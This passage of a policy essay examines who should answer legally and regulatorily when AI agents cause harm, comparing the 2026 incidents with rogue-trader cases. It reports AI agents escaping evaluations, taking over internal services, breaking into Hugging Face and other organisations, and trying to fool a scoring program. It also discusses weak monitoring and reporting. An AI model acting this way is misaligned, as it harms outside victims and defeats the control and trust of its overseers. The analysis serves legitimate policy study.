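Two differences favour the AI firms. Tests of dangerous abilities can protect people, whereas Kerviel's secret bets had no public value, and penalties that made such tests too risky could leave everyone less safe. The technology is also newer, and developers had little experience of large groups of agents working together without permission, whereas banks had known for decades that a trader should not run his own back office. That inexperience is a reasonable excuse for being surprised the first time, but not for restarting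 afterwards.

### The responsibility gap

A more fundamental objection is that no human may deserve the blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that people can fairly answer for a machine only if they know enough about how it will behave and can control it. The maker of an ordinary machine meets that condition because it decides what the machine does. But a machine that learns may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator can predict, and then it seems unfair to blame either. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

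Deborah Johnson replied in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that whether a responsibility gap appears depends on human choices. People decide whether to use a machine they do not fully understand, and they can decide in advance who will answer for it. Sven Nyholm's *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018) argues that such machines usually act in collaboration with people who set their goals, supervise them and can stop or change them. On this view, those people remain responsible even when they do not choose each action.

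Both replies work well against OpenAI, whose staff chose to run the test, could stop it, and knew by early July that agents were escaping. A person who knows that a machine is unpredictable can respond by giving it less access. Matthias's argument is stronger for the first unauthorised notes, on 12 May, because staff had not yet seen agents do anything similar in this evaluation.

John Danaher described a different gap in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016). When people are harmed, they often want to punish somebody who deserves it. If a robot caused the harm, there may be no such person, even if a company can pay compensation. Danaher warned that people could then look for scapegoats. A junior engineer who approved one step of a long automated task would be an easy target, much as Elish predicted with her moral crumple zones.

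In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also distinguish deserving blame from other kinds of responsibility. Officials and firms may owe the public an explanation, and people who build or use a system may have a duty to prevent harm. A developer can owe an explanation and better precautions even if no employee did anything wicked.

The gap is most plausible for a small business that buys an agent, follows the developer's instructions and gives it sensible limits. If the agent then harms a stranger in a way the business could not have foreseen, blaming the business seems unfair, and the developer may know nothing about how the business used it. But someone still has to bear the stranger's loss.

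## How courts could assign liability

Since 1 January 2026, a defendant in a California civil case cannot avoid liability by arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. The ban, in section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the system, so it covers a small business that bought access to a model as well as the laboratory that trained it. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted".

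It is narrow because a defendant keeps its other arguments. The firm can still offer evidence that it did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it. It can also point to the comparative fault of "any other person or entity", which lets a court divide blame and damages by percentage. A jury could assign 20 per cent of the blame to a careless victim or 30 per cent to the company that supplied the model, but presumably none to the model itself.

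### The arguments over California's law

The section began as AB 316, a bill by Assemblywoman Maggy Krell. In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), her office quotes her calling it "a simple but powerful guardrail". One of its sponsors, the Organization for Social Media Safety, did not want to wait decades while social media companies tested the theory that autonomous AI, rather than the companies themselves, was responsible for the harm.

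An analysis for legislators, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), found no example of anyone winning a case with that theory. Its one example of an attempt was Air Canada's chatbot case, which the airline lost. The bill was therefore a precaution. Courts do not yet seem to have published any rulings on the section.

TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill as first written. They accepted its aim but feared that a court might exclude all evidence about an AI system, even evidence relevant to causation, foreseeability or another party's fault. The Senate amended the bill in September 2025, and the exceptions in the final text match the opponents' list almost word for word. The Children's Advocacy Institute (2025), another sponsor, then told the governor that no opposition remained and that the bill only clarified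 "what even the opposition agrees should be the law".

The law probably changes little, since both sides accept it so readily. One supporter, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, admitted that the bill would not make claimants' cases any easier to prove, and said it would have liked the state to go further.

### "We could not have foreseen this"

A developer in California can no longer defend itself by arguing that the agent acted on its own, but it can use much of the same evidence to argue that no reasonable firm would have expected what the agent did. It could point out, for example, that nobody suggested the target and that earlier versions of the model had never behaved that way. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) that courts might struggle with foreseeability when a system that learns behaves unpredictably.

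The change of argument still matters because the autonomy defence, if courts had accepted it, could have protected careless firms as well as careful ones. A firm that pleads surprise has to discuss what it knew and should have known, and the claimant can then demand its alerts, test results and internal messages.

A firm's claim that it was surprised also becomes less believable with every published incident. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), the lawyer Elimu Kajunju argues that only the first company whose agents hacked an outsider could say it did not know they might. Kajunju was discussing the federal hacking law, but the argument is stronger in negligence, where the claimant need only show what a reasonable firm would have expected. A shop whose scheduling agent deletes a supplier's files can still claim surprise more credibly than a company that tests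 AI for hacking ability.

A firm might instead argue that the agent's decision broke the chain of causation between the firm's carelessness and the harm. Courts sometimes accept this when a stranger does something unexpected, but Deloitte's similar argument about Leeson's lies failed because Deloitte should have detected them.

### A $10 million loss

An invented example shows how much the outcome depends on the legal route. Suppose a firm trains its own AI agent and sets it to collect prices from suppliers' websites. Twice in one week, a monitoring program alerts staff that the agent has tried to get around a login page. They close both alerts without investigating. The agent then breaks into a parts wholesaler's computers in search of prices and deletes its order records. The wholesaler loses $10 million, partly from rebuilding the records and partly from lost sales. Because the wholesaler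 had put off a security update, a court assigns it 20 per cent of the fault.

| Route | What somebody must prove | The firm's best answer | What the wholesaler might receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence in supervision | The firm was careless and its carelessness caused the loss | It could not have foreseen or prevented the break-in | $8 million |
| Treating the model like an employee | The agent did something that would be a legal wrong if a person did it, in the course of its work | A model cannot commit a legal wrong, or the act had nothing to do with its task | $8 million, or possibly $10 million |
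| Strict liability | The agent caused the loss and, under most such laws, was defective | The law does not cover this claimant or this kind of loss | Nothing under the EU's directive, but perhaps $8 million or more under a broader law |
| Corporate crime | The firm committed an offence with the necessary knowledge or intent | Nobody at the firm knew of the break-in or wanted it | Nothing directly, unless the court orders compensation |

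### Negligence in supervision

A California Legislature analysis explains that, under California law, a negligence claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the loss. The two alerts are the wholesaler's best evidence of a breach. The firm could reply that it had installed a monitor, but this only shows that it had the means to check. In *Re Barings*, the court expected directors to supervise the people they trusted, and a judge could likewise expect a firm to supervise an agent it trusts.

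The wholesaler must also show that a proper response to the alerts would have prevented its loss. That is easy here, because staff could have switched the agent off before the break-in. If the first alert had come when the wholesaler had already lost $4 million, ignoring it could have caused only the remaining $6 million. After the 20 per cent reduction, the wholesaler would receive $4.8 million, unless it could also prove earlier carelessness.

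The type of loss could also make damages harder to recover. American and English courts are reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial losses when nobody was hurt and no property was damaged. The firm would argue that this rule covers the lost sales, and the two sides might also dispute whether deleted records count as damaged property. The $8 million is therefore closer to the most a court would award than to the likely amount.

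Judges have little guidance on how careful a firm must be. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that few precedents exist even for cases with clear victims, and that a model's behaviour depends on both its developer and the business using it. The Trump administration nevertheless prefers existing liability law to new safety rules. If judges have to set the standard of care case by case, firms may not learn for years what the law requires.

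If the firm had bought the model, it and the developer would each have reason to blame the other. Suppose the court put 50 per cent of the fault on the firm, 30 per cent on the developer and 20 per cent on the wholesaler. If each company owed only its own share, the wholesaler would collect $5 million from the firm and $3 million from the developer, but would lose the $5 million if the firm went bankrupt. The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, recommends joint and several liability, under which the wholesaler could collect the whole $8 million from either company and leave the two to divide the cost between themselves. This protects the victim, but it can make a developer pay mainly for its customer's carelessness.

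### Treating the model like an employee

If a human employee had broken into the wholesaler's computers to get the prices, the firm would probably be vicariously liable. Johnson reports that Paul Ohm made a similar comparison at the Senate hearing in September. He told senators that if they replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the Hugging Face incident, the reports would read like an indictment containing a confession.

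The comparison with rogue traders is persuasive about the conduct, but vicarious liability still requires a wrong by someone other than the firm. Courts could pretend that a human had done what the agent did. Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* calls this the "Fictive Approach" and objects that it could lead judges to overlook important differences between people and AI systems. The paper suggests giving agents real legal duties, so that a court could find that an agent had breached one and make the company behind it pay.

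That is a large change to make for a $10 million claim. A court could reach the same result by treating the agent's acts as the firm's own, much as the tribunal in *Moffatt* treated the chatbot's words as the airline's. Deciding which acts to attribute to the firm would be harder.

The agent in the example was looking for prices, as the firm wanted, so the break-in was closely connected with its work. The connection would be much weaker if the agent had used the wholesaler's machines to mine cryptocurrency for reasons unrelated to its task. But a firm that says its agent abandoned the task is very nearly saying that the agent acted autonomously. Section 1714.46 could therefore matter more on this route than in negligence, and a court might have to decide whether the section bars that argument.

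The wholesaler could win without the alerts, though its own carelessness would probably still reduce the award to $8 million. It might recover the full $10 million if the court treated the break-in as deliberate, because some legal systems do not reduce damages for a deliberate wrong when the victim was careless. The Versailles court, however, did reduce them in Kerviel's case. To treat the break-in as deliberate, the court hearing the wholesaler's claim would also have to decide whether an agent can do anything deliberately, a question it would not face in a negligence claim.

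The employee rule would be hardest on a small business that had bought the agent and could not inspect it. The business could try to recover any damages it paid from the developer, unless their contract ruled this out.

### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for certain kinds of harm even if it took reasonable care. Manufacturers of defective products are the usual example. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that firms put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still governs earlier ones.

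The revised directive would not help the wholesaler, or companies such as Hugging Face, recover their own losses, because only natural persons can claim under it. It covers death, injury, damage to property unless the property is used exclusively for professional purposes, and loss of data unless the data is used for any professional purpose. If the agent had also deleted an employee's family photographs, the employee could sue for the cost of restoring them.

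An individual who can claim still has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage. If the technology makes this excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The developer can argue in defence that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may remove this defence. Foreseeability can therefore still matter under strict liability, but it is harder for the developer to rely on, because its own staff's ignorance is no defence if the knowledge existed elsewhere.

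Product liability is also poorly suited to accidents during testing. OpenAI never planned to release the research model that led the intrusion into Hugging Face, and a developer in that position could argue that it had not put a product on the market or into service in the EU.

American law is moving towards treating AI systems as products too. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a court let a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer proceed without deciding whether the developer was liable. The proposed AI LEAD Act would settle the question by classifying AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Sen. Josh Hawley's office.

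The proposed SAFE AI Act is closer to what the wholesaler needs. Its discussion draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026). The outline that the bill's sponsors released in November mentioned civil penalties and the states' freedom to adopt stronger rules, but not compensation for victims (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

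Such a clause might make the developer pay however careful it had been, in which case the wholesaler would win without mentioning the alerts. Or it might only prevent the developer from using its lack of intent as a defence. The wholesaler would then still have to prove carelessness and would gain little from the clause. The final wording would also have to settle whether the victim's own fault reduces the award. The wholesaler would receive $8 million if it does and $10 million if it does not.

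Other proposals differ in how much a claimant must prove. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter control of AI, has drafted a state bill under which victims of catastrophic harm would not have to prove "negligence, defect, or absence of human control". The wholesaler's loss is probably too small for that bill to apply. The bill would also cancel contracts that make somebody else cover a frontier developer's liability, which would help small businesses that had to accept such terms.

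A companion bill from the Future of Life Institute requires a defect for liability. A court would decide whether a model is defective by considering how well people could control it, what security measures the developer had, and how thoroughly the developer had tested it. A court would examine much the same facts in a negligence case, so strict product liability may be less strict than its name suggests.

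### Corporate crime

The defence that nobody told the agent to do it is strongest in criminal law. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, requires prosecutors to show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, who used to run the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider such a charge for these incidents under the present statute. In the example, the staff who closed the alerts knew at most that the agent had tried to pass a login page, and did not know about the wholesaler.

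Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to change this with their AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make operators and developers of agents liable for hacking under both criminal and civil law (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Operators would be liable if they were reckless, according to a Taiwanese news report (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). Developers would be liable if they lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that their agent was capable of hacking.

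The firm in the example is both operator and developer, and the two alerts would count against it in both roles. The test for developers is close to ordinary negligence. That is a sensible basis for making a company pay damages but a harsh one for imprisoning people, and Murphy has suggested that executives could go to prison. The easiest person to convict might be the employee who closed the alerts, even if senior managers had given that employee hundreds to handle a day.

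Good controls can help a company a great deal in a criminal case. They helped persuade prosecutors not to charge Morgan Stanley over Peterson's bribery, and they can also reduce a convicted company's fine. The US federal sentencing guidelines give each company a culpability score, which starts at five points, and take off three for an effective compliance programme. Lowering the score from five to two reduces the recommended fine from between one and two times a base amount to between 0.4 and 0.8 times that amount. The firm would struggle to call its programme effective after ignoring two alerts.

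British law offers another model. Under an offence in force since September 2025, a large organisation is guilty if an employee or other associate commits fraud for its benefit, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. Prosecutors do not have to show that senior managers knew. The offence requires a person to have committed the fraud, so it would not cover an AI agent acting alone. A legislature could write a similar offence for break-ins by AI agents and require the firm, which has the records, to prove that its procedures were reasonable.

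### Testing less, or looking less

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) presents liability as a direct financial reason to look for risks before releasing a model. Critics of strict liability worry that it discourages developers from doing risky but useful work. Institute for Law & AI commentary replies that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause, so a system that does more good than harm should still be worth building.

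That reply is weaker for safety tests, because much of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose a test has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $10 million loss, an expected cost of $100,000. The developer gains $60,000 from the test and the public gains $500,000. A developer that must pay for any harm will cancel the test, although society would be much better off with it.

But the developer could make the test safer. If spending $20,000 to cut off internet access removes nearly all the risk, the developer still comes out about $40,000 ahead and has no reason to cancel. A developer that skipped this precaution would probably be liable in negligence too, since $20,000 is far less than the expected loss. Strict liability therefore costs developers more than negligence does only for the risk that remains after reasonable precautions. OpenAI and AISI both had fairly cheap precautions available,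 so the objection is weak in their cases. It is stronger for tests that need live internet access, and public money could cover some of that remaining risk.

Negligence has a different weakness, because it can reward a firm for not monitoring its AI agent. The wholesaler's best evidence is the two alerts, which a firm with no monitoring program would not have produced. The wholesaler could reply that a reasonable firm would have monitored its agent, but would need experts to establish what monitoring was normal and what it would have revealed. The Institute for Law & AI suggests legal duties to test models for unexpected abilities and to watch for harm after release. Under such duties, failing to do either would itself be a breach. Even without them, judges could find a firm careless for not monitoring its agent, now that OpenAI requires monitoring for its own riskiest work.

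Strict liability removes this reward, because the firm pays whether or not it saw a warning and can save money by acting on one. The firm is still tempted to stay silent after a loss, because a victim who does not know whose agent caused it cannot sue. In Anthropic's July cases, the organisations that its models entered had not noticed the intrusions.

Some proposals offer protection from lawsuits in return for openness. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) describes immunity as a "carrot" for firms that accept outside audits and disclose how they work. Full immunity would be unfair to the wholesaler, which would in effect pay $8 million for the firm's good behaviour. SB 813, a 2025 Californian bill, proposed a milder version, in which courts would presume that a developer certified by an approved private body was not liable, but a claimant could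 try to rebut that presumption. It would be fairer still to reduce the firm's fine in return for openness, but not the victim's damages.

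## How regulators could assign responsibility

A regulator can act before anyone has suffered a loss, whereas a court usually has to wait until someone has and knows whom to sue. The regulator can penalise weak controls before they fail, demand records that no victim knows about, and make a firm say in advance which manager is responsible for what. Financial regulators have used such powers for decades, with mixed results, and lawmakers are now deciding how many of these powers to apply to AI developers.

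California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, the most capable AI models, as American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. Congress has passed none. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three federal proposals, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The main laws and proposals in December 2026 differ a good deal in what they demand:

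| Law or bill | Status | What a developer must do | What officials can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Seek civil penalties |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Much the same, but report within 72 hours | Seek civil penalties |
| EU AI Act | In force for the most capable general-purpose models | Assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents "without undue delay" | Demand information, evaluate models and impose fines |
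| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Publish a framework, pay for outside audits and report critical incidents | Suspend a model if a catastrophe is imminent |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Obtain approval before releasing an advanced model | Refuse approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Meet government standards and admit government evaluators | Block a release, or order a halt in an emergency |

### Penalties before any harm

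In June 2010 the FSA fined JPMorgan's London securities business £33.3 million for failing to keep some clients' money separate from the group's own. Nobody noticed the mistake for nearly seven years. No client lost anything, but clients might not have got their money back if the business had gone bankrupt in that time. The fine was larger than the one UBS paid after Adoboli lost $2.3 billion.

A regulator can impose a duty of control that a firm breaches by running a bad system, whether or not anyone is hurt. Under the market access rule that Knight Capital broke, for example, a broker without automatic limits is in breach even if nothing goes wrong.

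A similar duty for AI developers could bar them from testing a model's hacking ability with safeguards off unless the test is properly isolated, monitored, and overseen by somebody with clear authority to stop it. OpenAI would have been in breach by May 2026, weeks before its agents reached Hugging Face, because it ran its evaluations without the monitoring software it used elsewhere. An inspector could have identified the breach without predicting what the agents would do. AISI would also have been in breach, so the duty should cover government testers too.

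One objection is that banks have had such duties for decades and have kept repeating one another's mistakes. In May 2022, almost ten years after Knight's disaster, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but accidentally created an order to sell $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to a trading program, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. The trader had dismissed a pop-up with 711 warnings, only the first 18 of which were visible. British regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million in 2024, partly because it had no absolute limit that would have rejected the whole order.

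Citigroup's error suggests that rules do not prevent repetition, but also that automatic limits help, because Citigroup's limits stopped more than half of the order. Nobody can count the disasters that such rules have prevented. A better criticism is that a duty of control achieves little if regulators accept a firm's word that it has complied, as the FSA apparently did with UBS after 2008. An AI regulator should therefore ask for the results of attempts to break out of a test environment as well as a description of the barriers.

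Someone also has to define adequate control. Under the SAFE AI Act, the government would set the standards and could require developers to keep "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". The FRONTIER Act would leave more to the firms. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the July version, under which a large developer would write and follow its own safety framework, and the regulator would set minimum requirements for its contents. The penalty for a violation could reach $1 million a day. Hashim and colleagues consider the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards.

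In a letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations (ARI, 2026) argue that companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules". The banking cases partly support them. Société Générale's staff mostly followed the bank's procedures, but the procedures were inadequate. However, fixed government standards can quickly go out of date in a field where developers had little experience of large groups of agents a year ago. A sensible compromise would be for the government to require that agents not reach outside systems without permission, and to let each developer choose its own barriers, provided it can prove they work.

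The duty also needs to cover tests. The SAFE AI Act would have evaluators examine models before a developer deploys them, even internally. That would not have prevented the escapes of July 2026, because the agents at OpenAI and AISI escaped during evaluations. A law that demands more evaluations without regulating how developers and officials run them could even increase the danger. In *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, Kelley (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face intrusion, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted the FRONTIER Act to include provisions on containing models.

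### The Senior Managers Regime

British regulators long found it hard to penalise a manager who was careless but honest. The FSA decided to fine John Pottage, who ran UBS's wealth management business in London, £100,000 for being too slow to order a full review of the business's controls. UBS itself had paid an £8 million fine in 2009 after employees of that business made unauthorised trades with customers' money. Pottage had found problems and begun to fix them, and in April 2012 a tribunal cancelled his fine because the FSA had not proved that his response was unreasonable.

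The Senior Managers Regime, which Britain introduced for banks in 2016 and later extended to most financial firms, was meant to make responsibility clearer. A regulator normally has to approve senior managers before they start work. Each has a statement of responsibilities, a document that sets out which parts of the business he or she answers for. Under what regulators call the duty of responsibility, a regulator can penalise a senior manager if it proves three things:

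1. The firm broke a regulatory requirement.
2. The manager was responsible for the part of the business where this happened.
3. The manager did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach or stop it continuing.

The second point is usually easy to prove, because the manager has already accepted the responsibility in writing. At Barings, by contrast, Leeson's superiors each thought that somebody else was watching his trades. The third point resembles the test in *Re Barings*, and it protects managers who ask sensible questions and receive convincing lies. Parliament planned to make managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but dropped the idea before it took effect. The regulator must therefore still prove that they did not, which the FSA failed to do in Pottage's case.

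Sanctions against senior managers have been rare. In 2018 the regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify a whistleblower. That case concerned his own behaviour, not his supervision of anyone else. The closest parallel to an AI accident is probably the case of Carlos Abarca, the chief information officer of TSB. The bank moved its customers to a new computer system in April 2018, and many could not use their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks' financial soundness, fined Abarca £81,620 for not doing enough to check that TSB's main supplier was ready. Nobody had acted dishonestly or gone rogue. The PRA applied a conduct rule that also requires senior managers to take reasonable steps.

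A handful of cases in ten years may mean either that the regime has made managers more careful or that regulators find it too hard to use. Some indirect evidence suggests that people take it seriously. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) reports complaints from several firms that the regime deters foreign candidates, especially Americans, from taking senior jobs in Britain. This is a real drawback for the firms, but it also suggests that candidates expect regulators to enforce the regime.

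The government consulted on changes in July 2025 and announced its plans in April 2026, aiming to halve the regime's administrative burden. It intends to:

- take the Certification Regime, which makes firms certify less senior staff as fit for their jobs every year, out of legislation and let regulators design a replacement
- let firms appoint some senior managers by notifying the regulator, without waiting for approval
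- move the detailed requirements for statements of responsibilities from legislation into the regulators' own rules
- end the statutory duties to report every breach of the conduct rules and to train staff in them

These plans need new legislation. The regulators have already made smaller changes under their existing powers. Most of these changes took effect on 24 April 2026, according to the FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review* (2026).

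None of this removes senior managers' personal accountability. Most of the complaints were about paperwork below that level. Firms with many certified staff reported thousands of individual assessments a year, and several respondents told the Treasury that the certificate had become a formality. Morgan Stanley's training records had a similar weakness. But some respondents warned that cutting the number of senior roles too far could leave nobody responsible for some risks, particularly in complex or international groups. An AI regulator could avoid much of the paperwork by starting with perhaps four or five roles at each large laboratory.

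One of those roles should cover dangerous evaluations, including any decision to restart one after an accident. OpenAI has never named the person who approved the restart on 7 July. With a statement of responsibilities, the regulator would have known before the restart whom to ask. Reasonable steps for that person would probably have included asking whether any other team had seen agents escape, and at least one had.

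The firm has to name a senior manager before anything goes wrong, when it cannot yet know who would be convenient to blame. This protects the junior engineer who approved one step or closed one alert, even though naming managers can look like the search for scapegoats that Elish and Danaher feared.

A bigger obstacle is that the British regime depends on licensing. A bank needs permission to operate, so its regulator can insist on approving the people who run it. AI developers need no such permission in the United States, and the MONITOR Act would license models, not companies or managers. In Trahan's summary of the FRONTIER Act, the duties fall on the developer as a company. Congress could require developers to name responsible executives without creating a licensing system, but it would have to give the regulator another way to penalise those executives, such as personal fines.

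### Independent inquiries

A named manager can tell a regulator who made a decision, but the regulator still needs an inquiry to find out why. British regulators can require a firm to pay for a report by a "skilled person", usually an accountant, lawyer or consultant. The regulator defines the questions, and can appoint the investigator itself if it does not trust the firm to do so. Under OpenAI's arrangement with METR and Redwood, by contrast, the company decided that the review would not cover its safeguards or earlier decisions.

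Such an inquiry depends on evidence that the firm may not want to keep. American brokers must keep their staff's business messages whether or not anyone suspects a problem. In September 2022 the SEC and the American derivatives regulator fined a group of Wall Street firms a total of $1.8 billion because employees had discussed business on personal phones and the firms had not kept the messages. The regulators did not have to show that any investor had lost money. The equivalent records at an AI laboratory would be the agents' transcripts, the alerts, and the messages in which staff decided how to respond. With only the transcripts, investigators could establish what the agents did on 27 June, but not why OpenAI's responders let them continue.

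Investigators also need witnesses. SB 53 protects some employees who report serious dangers to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. It doesn't clearly protect employees who speak to an outside reviewer such as METR, and Korbak and Balesni said they were dismissed for doing so. OpenAI disputes their account. A law should not excuse employees who leak trade secrets, but it could allow staff to answer an official investigator's questions freely and forbid the company from punishing them for it. The Staley case is a useful precedent because the chief executive was personally fined for trying to identify a whistleblower.

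The inquiry should also be independent of the regulator, since both Barings inquiries went easier on their own country's authorities. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents, while a different agency regulates airlines. The Board invites manufacturers and airlines to contribute engineers, but it keeps out their lawyers and insurers and writes the conclusions itself. The same arrangement could help AI investigators, since only the developer's staff may fully understand its systems, but a company's engineers may steer investigators away from its mistakes.

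The Board's conclusions about the cause of an accident cannot be used as evidence in a claim for damages, although its factual findings generally can. This restriction makes people more willing to talk, and still leaves victims with most of the evidence they need. The inquiries that state attorneys general have opened into OpenAI, by contrast, are meant to decide whether the company broke the law, so its staff and lawyers have good reason to say as little as possible.

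### Incident reports

An inquiry can begin only if someone outside the firm knows an accident happened. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, explains that SB 53 trusts developers to manage their own risks but gives officials enough evidence to check them. The report says California still needs to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents.

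Much of the difficulty in assigning responsibility comes from how SB 53 defines a critical safety incident. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer counts only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke deception and the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the agents were mostly trying to fool a scoring program, so the intrusion probably did not qualify.

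The FRONTIER Act's definition looks broader, because Trahan's summary lists "loss of control" without requiring any injury. That would plausibly cover agents that take over an internal service and keep escaping, though the final text might narrow the definition.

The position in Europe is less clear. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property. The Act's voluntary code of practice gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. As with product liability, OpenAI could argue that the reporting duty did not cover its unreleased research model, but GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved and already on the market. The European Commission gained the power to fine such developers only in August 2026, after the event.

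Financial firms in Britain have a much wider duty under the FCA's Principle 11, which requires them to tell the regulator anything of which it "would reasonably expect notice". The phrase is vague, but it sets no threshold, so a firm can't avoid reporting an embarrassing event by finding that it falls just below one. A regulator would plainly expect to hear that AI agents had taken administrator control of a company's internal systems.

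Reporting deadlines also matter. OpenAI's responders discovered that break-in on 5 and 6 July, and the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. Under a 72-hour deadline, officials would have learned the facts by 9 July, in time to ask why the evaluations were running again. Under California's 15-day deadline, the report could have arrived more than a week after the attack.

Even a 72-hour reporting deadline would have been too slow to help AISI, whose agents began attacking outsiders only a day after Anthropic identified its own three incidents. The law should therefore require an immediate warning to everyone else testing the model and a full report to the regulator later. A regulator could also pass warnings between competitors, who may be reluctant to share them directly.

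The most serious objection to compulsory reporting is that, like negligence claims, it may discourage firms from looking for problems. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion and then received subpoenas from several states. Another developer could reasonably conclude from this that it is safer not to look.

American pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to a system that NASA runs. If the mistake was unintentional and the pilot reports it within ten days, the aviation regulator usually imposes no penalty. Crimes and accidents do not qualify. An AI regulator could likewise promise not to fine developers for near misses they report promptly, and impose heavy penalties for hiding them. That promise should not cover repeated failures, or a developer might keep reporting the same escape without fixing its cause.

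### Evaluators inside laboratories

Reports still contain only what a firm notices and chooses to include. Senator Adam Schiff, who introduced the MONITOR Act, argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) for "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies. Of the three federal proposals, the SAFE AI Act would give this job to government evaluators, while the FRONTIER and MONITOR bills would give it to licensed private organisations.

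In the July version of the FRONTIER Act, each of the very largest developers would have to hire one of these organisations and give it access to unredacted records at any time. If the assessor decided that a model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary. The obvious weakness is that the developer would choose and pay its assessor, as Barings paid its auditors. The sponsors seem to have anticipated this, since the bill's summary provides for a yearly official report on whether assessors are independent of the industry. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force, without waiting for Congress, has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

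Government evaluators avoid that conflict of interest, but a firm can still mislead them. In 2012 JPMorgan lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives traded from London, although its main American regulator had roughly 65 examiners working at the bank. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left important information out of what it gave the examiners, and that the examiners had not followed up repeated breaches of its risk limits. The Bank of England had likewise relied on Barings' explanations. Evaluators inside an AI laboratory should therefore read alerts and transcripts themselves rather than rely on managers' summaries.

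Regulators would also need to understand what they were reading. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal for compulsory evaluations by CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards. The proposal would let a developer release its model if CAISI missed a deadline, so the check would depend on CAISI having enough capable staff. The institute also noted that there are only about five frontier laboratories, and that government assessment might be faster and more independent than building a private evaluation industry. A few dozen well-paid specialists could cover five companies, whereas bank supervisors have to cover thousands.

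Keeping those specialists may be difficult. By the time *Trust but Verify* appeared, one of its contributors had joined Anthropic and one of its advisers had joined OpenAI. Another contributor had moved to the California office that receives incident reports. Such moves spread knowledge, but an official who hopes for a job at a laboratory may be reluctant to challenge it. Some middle-office staff at UBS similarly hoped to become traders.

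Evaluators also need the power to stop a developer's work. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal only on fresh findings. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. These are reasonable protections against a hasty or political decision. But the Secretary would first have to find a present or impending risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. On 7 July 2026, officials would have known only that agents had taken over one internal service at OpenAI. They could hardly have met that test, so they also need a lesser power to pause a single evaluation until the developer shows that its repairs work.

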